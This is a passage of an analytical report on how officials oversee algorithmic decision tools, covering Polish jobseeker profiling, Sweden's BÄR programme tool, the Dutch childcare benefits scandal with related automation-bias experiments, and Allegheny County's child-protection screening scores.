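Mazur and her co-authors compared the scoring formula with the law in 2025 and found that it contained political choices that went far beyond adapting a legal text for a computer. The ministry had set the coefficients and boundaries so that 20% of people would fall into the first category, 60% into the second and 20% into the third. It later changed the target to 15–70–15, and estimated in its own documents that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, although nothing about those people had changed. It had not statistically analysed unemployed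 people's needs or their chances of finding work. One question asked what the person would do to improve her chances, and willingness to work without a contract counted in her favour, even though Polish law requires a written one.

This makes it hard to say what counted as a wrong category. In the housing allowance example, an official could find the one correct wage figure. But a Polish officer who thought that a man in category III would benefit from a welding course could be right about his needs, which she was supposed to consider under the statute, even if the software had added up his points correctly.

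### How often officers changed the category

Officers changed about 0.58% of the categories that the software recommended, according to research by the digital rights foundation Panoptykon (2016). The foundation published its report in October 2015, so the figure covers at most the first seventeen months of profiling. AlgorithmWatch gives the rate as just under 1 in 100 and also describes the statistics as early. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, put corrections at below 4%, so the rate could have stayed the same or risen considerably after the early figure.

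As the first section explained, the catch rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. Nobody has measured the error rate of Polish profiling. If, for illustration, 5% of the categories were wrong, officers corrected at most 0.58 ÷ 5, or 11.6%, of the errors. Out of 100,000 people, 5,000 would have been in the wrong category and officers would have moved 580. Even if all 580 moves were right, 4,420 people would have stayed in the wrong category.

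The limit depends heavily on both numbers:

| Assumed share of wrong categories | Highest possible catch rate if officers override 0.58% | Highest possible catch rate if officers override 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | No limit |
| 5% | 11.6% | 80% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 20% |

At the early override rate, officers missed most of the errors under any of these assumptions. At a rate near 4%, they could have caught most of them unless errors were very common, but the calculation doesn't show that they did.

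An officer could also change the result through the sixteen answers she entered herself, and Polish researchers found that caseworkers sometimes chose answers with the category in mind. Suppose an officer expects a woman with a bad back to be placed in category III and thinks this would be a mistake. She can record a more hopeful answer about the woman's readiness to work, and the software may then recommend category II. When she confirms it, the log records agreement. The override rate therefore understates how often officers departed from what the software would otherwise have recommended, and the limit applies only to errors that remained after the answers were entered. Officers could also introduce errors this way, particularly because the ministry kept the scoring rules secret and they had to guess how much each answer counted.

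According to AlgorithmWatch, staff rarely overrode the software, mostly because they lacked the time to consider each decision in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a category they had changed. They had reason to worry, because they had to justify a choice only when it differed from the software's. A belief that the computer was objective may also have contributed, but AlgorithmWatch does not list it as a reason.

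Practice also varied between offices. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes some staff who treated the computer's decision as final and others who treated its category as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the category to suit the jobseeker's wishes. The national average of 0.58% could therefore combine a few offices where officers changed categories fairly often with many where they never did.

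### How profiling in Poland ended

Unemployed people could do little to expose errors themselves. The 2014 law gave them no right to learn how the software had reached its result, to challenge it, or to ask for a person to review it. Many complained under general administrative law instead. Panoptykon won access to the questions and scoring rules in court and published them. Some jobseekers then worked out how to get the category they wanted.

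The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, later found the system ineffective and liable to discriminate. The scoring rules treated men and women differently, and single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in category III. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal on more formal grounds, arguing that parliament should have decided which personal data the tool could use instead of leaving this to a minister. The tribunal agreed in 2018. The government could have tried to meet the objection by listing the data in a statute, but it decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

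Officers' power to change a category was supposed to be the safeguard, but it played no visible part in any of this. Campaigners, auditors and judges dealt with the scoring rules as a whole, whereas an officer could only correct one person's category at a time. A log showing that an officer agreed with the system in more than 99% of cases would, if anything, have reassured the ministry.

### Sweden's tool for choosing whom to help

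Unlike the Polish tool, Sweden's estimates each person's chance of finding work. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, examined it using the agency's documents and fifteen interviews from 2021, split about evenly between caseworkers and a group of managers and strategists. Their analysis draws partly on an earlier article by Carlsson about legal certainty in automated welfare decisions. The agency refused to let them see the model because it feared that people would manipulate their data or attack the system.

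The tool, known as BÄR, helps caseworkers decide who should join Prepare and Match, a programme in which outside providers give jobseekers training or guidance. BÄR uses a neural network, a kind of model that learns patterns from examples, and it is very hard to follow how it reaches its results. The agency trained it on 1.1 million past profiles collected over ten years. It estimates the probability that a jobseeker will have a job in six months. The estimate is based on the person's age, sex, education and unemployment record, and on facts about their postal area, such as local levels of unemployment, income, education and citizenship.

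A second step combines this probability with the length of the jobseeker's current unemployment and produces one of three recommendations: she is suitable for Prepare and Match, she is too near the job market for it and should manage with minor help such as digital services, or she is too far from the job market and needs a closer investigation. Under the December 2021 settings, a person with a 50% chance of a job who had been out of work for 500 days got a place on the programme. The agency sometimes adjusts the thresholds to fit its budget and target number of participants. It also has the system randomly reverse some recommendations close to a threshold, so that it can later compare similar people who did and did not take part.

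The tool counts as decision support because the caseworker formally makes the decision. But under the guidelines, she should follow the recommendation in most cases, and she has to contact a special working group within the agency if she wants to offer the programme to someone the tool has turned down. She can depart from a positive recommendation without such approval, and has to do so only if the jobseeker says they will be out of unemployment within three months.

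Berman and colleagues studied the first version of Prepare and Match. The agency introduced a second version in April 2023.

### What Swedish caseworkers could see

The caseworker's screen shows the recommendation and a ranked list of the ten factors that mattered most. The jobseeker receives the top four, in a standard text that caseworkers are told not to change. An example of a positive decision lists how long the person has been unemployed, her history of unemployment, the city she lives in and her working time.

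Such a list gives a caseworker very little to check. She cannot see from it whether living in Malmö counted for or against the person. A programmer fixed the length of current unemployment in first place, so it tops the list even when it hardly affected the outcome. The agency ranks the other factors with LIME, a technique that builds a simple model to approximate what the neural network did in a particular case. LIME's explanations can vary between runs and sometimes do not match the real reasons.

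The screen does not show the estimated probability or the thresholds. Berman and colleagues give the example of two people who have been out of work for a long time, one with a 5% chance of a job and the other with 45%. The tool judges both to be too far from the job market, so the caseworker sees the same recommendation for each. If she disagrees, she has a much stronger case for the second person, who is close to the threshold, but she has no way to know that. She also cannot tell whether a surprising recommendation is one that the system reversed at random.

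Caseworkers noticed the gap. In an interview for an outside evaluation, one said that she and her colleagues discussed the tool a lot because they could not work out why a client had received a negative result. Another told Berman and colleagues, "I absolutely think it is a black box," and a strategist also called it a black box. The agency had circulated an internal document with examples of how the model worked, such as that a lower level of education puts a person somewhat further from the job market. Staff probably would not have needed this document if they had understood the ranked lists. In the agency's own interviews, some caseworkers were frustrated that they did not control their cases.

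These complaints are about transparency, and a caseworker may find a tool confusing and still think it is usually right. But caseworkers could not judge how much to trust the tool, because neither the screen nor the decision letter showed its accuracy, overall or for any group.

### How often the Swedish tool was wrong

The agency tested the tool on past cases and found it right 68% of the time. It counted a result as right if the tool had judged a person too near the job market to need support and she was in work six months later, or if it had judged her to need support and she was still unemployed. Random guessing that recommended support equally often would have been right 57% of the time. The agency calls 68% "relatively high", but a rule that everybody needs support would have been right 82% of the time, because most jobseekers are still out of work after six months, though such a rule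 would be no use to an agency with limited places.

| Group | Accuracy | Share of those still unemployed whom the tool had judged to need support | Share of those who found work whom the tool had judged to need support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67% | 67% | About 32% |
| Women | 68% | 67% | About 26% |
| Young people | 56% | 47% | About 19% |
| People over 50 | 71% | 72% | About 32% |
| People with disabilities | 81% | 87% | About 79% |
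| People without disabilities | 64% | 62% | About 28% |
| Born in Sweden | 61% | 54% | About 20% |
| Born abroad | 73% | 76% | About 48% |

Berman and colleagues reconstructed the last column from the agency's other figures because the agency had not kept the original data. Of the young people still unemployed six months later, the tool had classified more than half as too close to the job market to need support. A caseworker who knew this would double-check such a result for a 20-year-old.

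By a rough calculation from these figures, about 82 of every 100 jobseekers are still unemployed after six months. The tool identifies about two thirds of them as needing support and misses about 27. It also wrongly classifies about 5 of the 18 who find work as needing support. About 27 of the 32 errors are therefore negative recommendations, for people wrongly classified as too near the job market. These errors are the hardest to correct, because a caseworker cannot reverse a negative recommendation without going to the working group.

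Some of those 27 result more from rationing than from flaws in the model. When the agency lowers its target for participants, the thresholds exclude more people who will stay unemployed, and a caseworker who let them all in would exceed the budget. With 32% of results wrong, caseworkers would have to override 16% of all results to correct half the errors, even if every override were right.

It is far from clear that caseworkers could choose well. In one test, the agency asked them to predict how long people would stay unemployed and compared their answers with those of a simple statistical model. The model identified about 60% of the people who went on to have long spells, while caseworkers identified about 10%. The model also raised more false alarms, at roughly 15% compared with 3% for caseworkers. Adding caseworkers' ratings of a person's motivation and skills did not improve the model's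 predictions. However, when Denmark's employment service built its own tool, the best predictor was the jobseeker's own guess at how long she would be out of work. Swedish caseworkers could ask for that guess in a meeting, but the tool does not use it. One manager argued that the assessment should rest on data the agency already holds, not on jobseekers' answers to questions from staff.

Nobody has compared the decisions of caseworkers who have the tool with those of caseworkers who do not. The accuracy figures treat "suitable for the programme" and "too far from the job market" as one result, so they do not measure how well the tool distinguishes between the two. Correctly predicting unemployment also does not show whether this programme would help.

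### Trust, workload, blame and rules

Many Polish officers thought poorly of the tool, which suggests that trust was not the main reason for the low override rate. In an official evaluation, 44% of respondents called profiling useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch describes these respondents as job centres, and GISWatch describes them as staff. According to AlgorithmWatch, 80% of job centres also wanted the system changed. The evaluation dates from several years after the 0.58% figure, so opinion may have worsened. Some officers might also have accepted a category as accurate but found it useless because they had no money to spend on the person. Even so, this much dissatisfaction would be surprising if nearly all officers had trusted the tool.

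The officers who adjusted their answers to get a different category are better evidence against the trust explanation, since they clearly did not want to leave the result to the software. They could have overridden its recommendation, but changing an answer was quicker, required no justification, and left no disagreement on record for a supervisor to find. One would expect this behavior from people who doubt a result but are short of time or afraid of blame.

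Those two motives are harder to separate, because the duty to justify an override produces both. Writing a justification takes time and puts the officer's name to a choice that would otherwise look like the ministry's. The workload was heavy. OECD figures show an average of 95 clients per job centre employee in 2014, counting staff who never met a client, and 863 per career counsellor. By 2022 the average per employee had fallen to 48. If time was the main obstacle, overrides should have become more common as caseloads fell while the system was in use. The later estimate of below 4% is consistent with such a rise but does not establish one.

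Changing a client's category may also have done little to help the client. Moving from category III to category II gave a client the right to apply for a course, but the job centre might have had no money for one. An officer who knew this could reasonably have skipped the paperwork, even if she distrusted the software and felt free to disagree with it.

In Sweden, the rules alone could keep overrides low. Even caseworkers who completely distrust BÄR have instructions to follow it in most cases and need the working group's help to reverse a refusal, so their compliance is almost no evidence of trust. In Poland, rules cannot be the whole explanation, because officers had the final say and practice differed between offices under the same national law. Local managers probably caused some of that variation. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research focused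 on the mental limits that lead people to rely too much on automated systems. Her study of the Polish tool finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how staff oversaw it.

Trust may still be a cause for some officers in some offices, and the Polish figures do not link individual officers' opinions of the tool to their overrides. The Swedish agency could learn more from its own case records, because its rule applies to refusals but not to offers. If caseworkers depart from offers much more often than from refusals, the working group probably keeps them from doing so with refusals. If they hardly ever depart from either, the agency would have to look at trust, workload and the general instruction to follow the tool.

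## Dutch experiments with civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

The records from Poland and Sweden cannot separate officials' trust in a system from their workload, their fear of blame and the rules on overriding. An experiment can better separate these factors, because researchers randomly assign the advice each participant receives and keep everything else the same. Two research teams ran such experiments with public officials in the Netherlands. One team surveyed civil servants in February 2021, a few weeks after a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the government, and used the scandal to explain its results.

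### How the tax authority chose which files to check

The Dutch state covers part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high-income families to 96% for low-income families. About 583,000 households receive this benefit, according to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority paid it in advance and calculated the final amount afterwards, and families that had received too much had to return the difference.

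From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits department used software called the risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. Each month, before payments went out, the model used a weighted set of indicators to score new applications and changes to existing ones, for both childcare and housing benefit. The department passed those with the highest scores to its staff. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model could also learn from experience and alter how it worked without a programmer specifying the change.

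One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", which gave applicants who were not Dutch higher risk scores. The benefits department's later review, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), mentions a second indicator with a discriminatory effect, the age of a person's citizen service number. The effect presumably arose because recent immigrants have newer numbers. The data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the department abandoned the model that month.

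The model did not decide who was entitled to a benefit. An official received the selected file and compared the application with the legal requirements. But she had no access to the information behind the score, so she could not tell whether it reflected something odd in the application or the applicant's nationality. The model's original purpose was to find applications likely to contain mistakes, and a parliamentary inquiry later found that the authorities had confused the risk of mistakes with the risk of fraud.

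Officials asked the parents they investigated for more evidence, often without telling them what was missing. The authority could stop the benefit and reclaim everything it had paid, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. Officials could label a parent a fraudster even for a minor mistake. If the parent had also received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against them, and they could no longer repay in instalments. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes or broke up. The department was under pressure to recover enough money to pay for its fraud checks, which gave it a reason to reclaim benefits whether or not its accusations were correct.

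A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

### What officials did with the selected files

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's article on their experiments, calls the scandal a "textbook example" of algorithmic bias meeting human bias. The department's figures only partly support the view that officials deferred to the algorithm. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of them. They left the amount alone or raised it in the remaining 30–40%, so they did not treat every selection as proof that something was wrong.

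The 60–70% figure also doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because officials often cut a benefit when a parent had failed to answer a letter. The department's reviewers looked at 100 childcare files in which officials had stopped the benefit after the model selected the application. In 88 of them, the parent had not fully answered a request for information, and officials had sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88. Some parents may not have been entitled to the money, but others may have been entitled to it and missed a letter.

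The reviewers wanted to know whether officials were harsher with applications that the model had selected than with those they checked for other reasons. They compared 600 childcare files selected by the model with 600 from families who received large amounts. They did the same for housing benefit, but the comparison group turned out to be unsuitable.

| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected because the benefit was large |
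|---|---|---|
| Officials phoned the family or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Officials sent a reminder after an incomplete reply or none | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Officials marked the family for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

The reviewers found no sign of harsher treatment. Officials were, if anything, more considerate in their phone calls and reminders to people the model had selected. But they were also more likely to mark these families for future checks, which sent every later application or change to an official, so a single selection could have lasting effects.

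The comparison has a serious weakness because the department also regarded families with large benefits as high risk, so officials had a reason to suspect both groups. To find out whether the model's selection made officials suspicious, the reviewers would have needed files that officials received without any label. The reviewers also chose not to assess whether any individual decision was right.

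Parents could be treated harshly without being selected by the model. The model selected more than 80,000 people, and the government has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal. Amnesty International reports that 42,000 parents had come forward by mid-2021, so many of them must have come under investigation in some other way and met the same strict rules. The scandal shows that putting an official between a model and a decision may protect nobody, but it is weak evidence that officials failed to protect parents because they trusted the model.

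### Three teachers and a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had begun their experiments before the scandal reached its peak. They asked participants to imagine sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Participants had to choose whose contract to end. Ordinary citizens can face this kind of decision because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents.

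A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher, which was favourable, mixed or negative, and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. The three teachers had scores of 4, 6 and 8. All participants read that the score was 95% accurate, but the researchers told a randomly chosen half that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it and the other half that consultants had.

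The score and the written evaluation always conflicted. The teacher who scored 4 never had the negative evaluation, and where the conflict was strongest, she had the best one. Participants who dismissed her therefore followed the score over the evaluation. The researchers counted this as automation bias if participants did it more often when they believed the score came from an algorithm.

The scenario resembles the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher whose employer dismissed her because of an algorithm's score despite her good record and reputation.

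In the second and third studies, the researchers also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Half the participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and half saw "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. If participants dismissed her more readily when she was named El Amrani, that would suggest selective adherence. The researchers used only participants of Dutch descent for this test.

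| Sample | Comparison | Share who followed the low score | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens, February 2020 | Algorithm or expert | 11.5% or 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| Study 2: 904 citizens, March 2020 | Algorithm or expert | 10.8% or 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| Study 2: 792 of these citizens | Moroccan-Dutch or Dutch name | 12.3% or 8.6% | 1.50 (0.95–2.40) |
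| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | Algorithm or expert | 4.8% or 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |
| Study 3: 1,203 of these civil servants | Moroccan-Dutch or Dutch name | 5.0% or 8.3% | 0.57 (0.35–0.91) |

In study 1, the odds of following the score were 0.130 (11.5 to 88.5) when it came from the algorithm and 0.135 (11.9 to 88.1) when it came from the expert. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 0.96. A ratio of 1 would mean that the source of the score made no difference.

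### No extra deference to the algorithm

None of the three studies found that people were more likely to follow a score because an algorithm had produced it. In the first two studies combined, 11.1% of participants followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the expert (odds ratio 1.07, confidence interval 0.77 to 1.48). At the upper end of that interval, about 15% would follow the algorithm. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with a strong preference for algorithms but compatible with a modest one.

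Participants rarely followed either source. They dismissed the teacher with the lowest score in about one case in ten, compared with the one in three expected from random choice. Roughly 80% of the citizens, and a higher share of the civil servants, dismissed the teacher with the negative written evaluation.

This may be good oversight, but the scenario has no right answer against which to judge it. Participants had been told that the score was 95% accurate, and they knew nothing about how reliable the personnel officer was. Someone who took the 95% at face value had good reason to follow the score. The experiment cannot show whether the majority resisted automation bias or showed algorithm aversion by disregarding the better evidence.

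### Thin evidence of selective adherence

In study 2, citizens were more likely to dismiss the teacher with the low score if she had a Moroccan-Dutch name (about 47 out of 383 people, compared with 35 out of 409 when she did not). The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks for an effect in one direction. That test is legitimate because the researchers had registered their prediction in advance, but the p-value on the usual two-sided test is 0.083.

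Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice selectively whether it comes from an algorithm or a human. But almost all of the difference between the two names came from participants who believed that consultants had produced the score. The share of them who followed it rose from 6.2% for the Dutch name to 12.9% for the Moroccan-Dutch name. Among participants who believed an algorithm had produced it, the share rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. The difference between these increases could be due to chance (p = 0.147), but an increase of one percentage point is very little evidence that people follow algorithms' advice selectively.

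Real decisions in American courts provide some support. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study by Stevenson of criminal cases in Kentucky, which had made risk scores mandatory before trial. Judges there were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar one for a black defendant. Because this pattern comes from court records rather than an experiment, the defendants may have differed in other ways that the judges could see. But the judges' decisions determined whether defendants waited for trial in jail, whereas the survey answers had no consequences.

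### Did the scandal make officials more alert?

The third study ran from 2 to 22 February 2021. A government-owned research programme invited 3,294 members of its civil servant panel, and 1,345 completed the survey. The respondents worked for ministries, municipalities, provinces, water boards, the armed forces and the police. They were significantly less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm, and also less likely to dismiss the teacher with the low score if her name was Moroccan-Dutch.

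Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal probably caused both results by making civil servants more aware of discrimination and the dangers of algorithms. About 63% of the participants knew that public bodies used algorithms, and a third of the whole sample gave the childcare benefits case as an example. Many criticized it without being asked. Among the 498 who had not known about such uses, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the expert, a difference that was not significant.

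This is suggestive, but the numbers are small. If those 498 people were evenly divided between the two conditions, about 17 followed the algorithm and 22 the expert, so a few different answers would have changed the result. People who know about government algorithms may also differ from their colleagues in other ways that could affect how they respond to a score, such as their education or type of work.

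The researchers randomly assigned the source of the score and the teacher's name, which makes it credible that these civil servants gave the algorithm less weight than the expert. But random assignment cannot explain why they did, because everyone in the sample had lived through the scandal. Nobody had given the same task to a comparable group of civil servants before the scandal, so the only earlier results come from citizens.

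Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it unlikely that training makes civil servants better than citizens at setting stereotypes aside, because other research has found discrimination among highly educated officials. They give more weight to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that one thinks will make one look good. The survey promised anonymity, but the invitation came from a panel with links to the government, weeks after the cabinet had resigned over discrimination. Civil servants might well have guessed from the name of a teacher in the study, El Amrani, that it was about discrimination.

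The samples also differed in other ways. The civil servants were 55 years old on average, against 47 for the citizens in study 2, and only 28.5% were women. They all saw the version with the sharpest conflict, in which the teacher with the lowest score had the most favourable written evaluation. The choice of version probably matters little, because the citizens responded similarly to both. The researchers found no sign that age, gender or education changed the algorithm's effect among the civil servants.

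An experiment could have tested the scandal's effect by showing a random half of the participants a short account of it before the task. In February 2021, most of the other half would have been thinking about the scandal anyway, so the reminder might work better some years later. Repeating the survey with the same panel would show whether their caution had faded.

Even if the scandal changed officials' behaviour, it may not have made them better overseers. A better overseer rejects more of the wrong scores and still accepts the right ones. These civil servants saw only cases in which the score conflicted with the other evidence, and they gave the same score less weight when it came from an algorithm. Officials who had simply come to dislike algorithms would have done the same.

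### One survey decision and a year of files

A single hypothetical decision can isolate the effect of labelling advice as algorithmic, which case records cannot do. These experiments cast doubt on the idea that people defer to an algorithm when they first use it merely because it is an algorithm. They provide much less evidence about officials who have worked with one for years.

The teacher survey showed the warning sign next to the score, so participants did not have to search for it. An official handling the office cleaner's claim has to open the payslips first. The survey would be closer to the official's situation if it put the written evaluation behind a link and recorded who opened it.

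The conflict was also present in every case, whereas most recommendations that officials see are correct. An official would probably notice an error if she had only one file to read that day, but she may miss it when she has dozens to read in a morning.

Participants had also never used the score before, so they lacked the good experience that may lead officials to trust a system and check it less. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this may be why their results differ from those in aviation, where people use reliable automation every day. They warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well, and they recommend experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly.

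Other features of office life might make officials more or less careful than the participants. The participants did not have to give a supervisor a written reason for departing from the score, and they had no queue of other decisions. On the other hand, an official who knows that a real teacher will lose her job may read the file more closely than somebody filling in a questionnaire.

### Police officers and escape routes

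*‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports an online experiment from May and June 2021 that gave Dutch police officers a task from their own work. About 400 officers received the invitation, and 124 took part. Each read up to three short scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the offender had fled, and the officer had to choose one of two places on a map to help seal off the area. A mock system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the escape routes and recommended one of the places.

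The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place they would normally choose. Robbers who attack cash machines usually escape in fast cars by motorway, for example, so a place near the motorway matched professional judgment and one on the road to the next town did not. The system recommended one of the two at random and gave a reason only in some cases. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

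| Average trust in the recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matched professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation contradicted it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted recommendations that matched their own judgment more than those that contradicted it, by about 0.38 points in the main statistical model (p = 0.003). The article interprets this as confirmation bias and concludes that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already think. The averages do not support "only", because recommendations that contradicted officers' judgment also scored well above the midpoint of 4.

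Officers who saw matching recommendations without a reason also had more general trust in technology than those who saw contradictory ones without a reason. The gap was under 0.6 points, but the two groups' trust in the recommendation itself differed by only 0.53. Selten and colleagues suggest that seeing a matching recommendation may have improved officers' opinion of technology. If the gap existed before they saw the recommendations, it could explain part of the result.

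Officers who trusted the system more were slightly more likely to go where it recommended. Each additional point of trust multiplied the odds of doing so by about 1.28. The 0.38-point difference in trust between matching and contradictory recommendations would therefore raise an officer's chance of following from, for example, 60% to about 62%. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so an officer who already preferred a place may have both gone there and approved of the recommendation because of that preference.

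The experiment originally included a group that received no recommendation, but the researchers left it out because it did not help to test their hypotheses. That group could have shown how often officers choose the place near the motorway when nobody advises them. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether an officer who went to the recommended place was following the system or would have gone there anyway.

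The scenarios did not establish where the offender had actually gone, so officers who rejected a recommendation that contradicted their experience might have been correcting an error or ignoring a useful discovery. Selten and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and add that officers are unlikely to catch an error that agrees with their prejudices. They therefore argue that organisations need safeguards beyond the individual officer. They cite a comparison of predictive policing which found that Dutch officers treated their system as a "helping hand", while German officers could not depart from theirs as easily.

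### Cadets and advice that was known to be wrong

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a newer experiment, avoids the problem of having no right answer by classifying the advice participants received as correct or incorrect. It compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice.

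The cadets' training may have made them more sceptical, or the academy may attract and select more careful people. But they did not seem similarly better at accepting correct advice. This is a problem for any agency that trains officials by warning them about automation bias, because those officials may catch more of the system's errors but also override more of its correct outputs.

The asymmetry between the two kinds of mistake needs some caution, because how often each can occur depends on the proportion of advice that is correct. Cadets are also a poor substitute for benefit officials, because they are young and still in training, and have not spent years using a system that is nearly always right.

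### What explanations changed

In the police experiment, adding reasons to the system's recommendations had no statistically significant effect on officers' trust (p = 0.328), although officers noticed that these recommendations were more detailed. Many designers and regulators hope that reasons will help officials judge a system's advice better. The reasons in this experiment were short and specific. An officer might read that the system recommended the place near the motorway because robbers often flee that way, or the other place because it would stop them from reaching the next town.

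For the contradictory recommendations, average trust was slightly higher with an explanation (4.98) than without one (4.73), which hints at an effect that a larger study might confirm. Selten and colleagues doubt that such a small difference would matter in practice. They tested only explanations of individual recommendations, not of how the system worked in general.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations in words, pictures or both with retired police officers and lay people. Combining the two increased the retired officers' trust in a predictive policing system but did not improve their decisions. None of the explanations helped either group develop appropriate trust.

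More trust can weaken oversight. Suppose an explanation makes officials 10% more likely to follow every recommendation, right or wrong. They will accept more of the right ones but catch fewer of the wrong ones. If the system is usually right, their decisions will improve on average even though their oversight gets worse. To improve oversight, an explanation has to lower trust in the wrong recommendations. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) accordingly set appropriate reliance as the goal for the police, meaning that officers neither stubbornly reject recommendations nor complacently accept them.

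Citizens seem to respond differently from serving officers. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found in two experiments that any kind of explanation increased trust among people using digital police services. They suggest that people may appreciate the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. An officer who has attended dozens of robberies has her own view of where the offenders went, so a sentence about motorways tells her little new.

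An explanation might have been more useful in the Dutch benefits department, where officials did not know why the model had selected a file. If the screen had listed "Dutch citizenship: no" among the reasons for a high score, an official would still have had to check the application for mistakes, but she would have known that the model was using nationality and could have objected.

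## Child protection screeners in Allegheny County who were shown wrong scores

The Dutch civil servants and police officers responded to invented cases that had no right answer. Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made thousands of real decisions while a software fault was producing wrong risk scores for many of the cases. The county later calculated the correct scores, so researchers could check whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

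### What the score predicts and who sees it

The county's hotline takes reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse. For neglect and other concerns short of abuse, staff decide whether to send an investigator to the family (screen the report in) or not (screen it out). They make more than 80 decisions a day, according to a 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Before 2016 they had no assessment tool, and the department reports that they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

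The county asked for proposals in 2014 and chose a team from Auckland University of Technology, as described in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool went live in August 2016. Its first version used county records on earlier referrals, criminal justice, behavioural health and public benefits to predict how likely each child was to be reported again within two years if staff screened the report out, and how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if they screened it in. The tool turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest. If one of three siblings scored 17 for foster care and every other score was lower, the screener saw 17.

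The screener sees this score late in the process. She first questions the caller and can use ClientView, a program that displays the county's records, to look up everyone involved. Handling a call takes 25 to 35 minutes on average. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that she has already made her recommendation by the time she runs the tool. Her supervisor then reads the report and the score and makes the final decision. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

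If a child scored 18 or more for foster care, the tool flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still screen it out after documenting the reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors did so for 21% of flagged children. Figures in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) imply a rate of 34% for a different sample. Both rates are far above the share of categories that Polish employment officers changed.

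### Zeros in place of family histories

For at least the first sixteen months, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero. Suppose a teacher reports a boy who comes to school hungry. His family has had two earlier referrals and his father has been in jail. The tool receives zeros for both facts, so the screener sees a score of 12 instead of 17. But ClientView still shows her the referrals and the jail record, so she can look up the correct information, like the official with the office cleaner's claim.

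In a later working paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analysed 10,946 referrals between August 2016 and December 2017 in which staff had a choice and the tool displayed a score. The score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Many of the errors were small, and the tool could not have avoided some of them because the county learned some details about the family only later, such as who the alleged perpetrator was.

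The fault had a larger effect on the flags:

| | Flag should have appeared | Flag should not have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Flag appeared | 891 | 41 |
| Flag did not appear | 1,958 | 8,056 |

The flag was missing from 69% of the referrals that should have had one.

### What staff did with wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues grouped referrals by the displayed score and, within each group, compared those where it was wrong with those where it was right. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the referrals whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. The two shares would have been the same if staff had simply followed the displayed score. Scores that were too high made little difference except in the top band, where staff were less likely to screen in a referral that should have scored lower.

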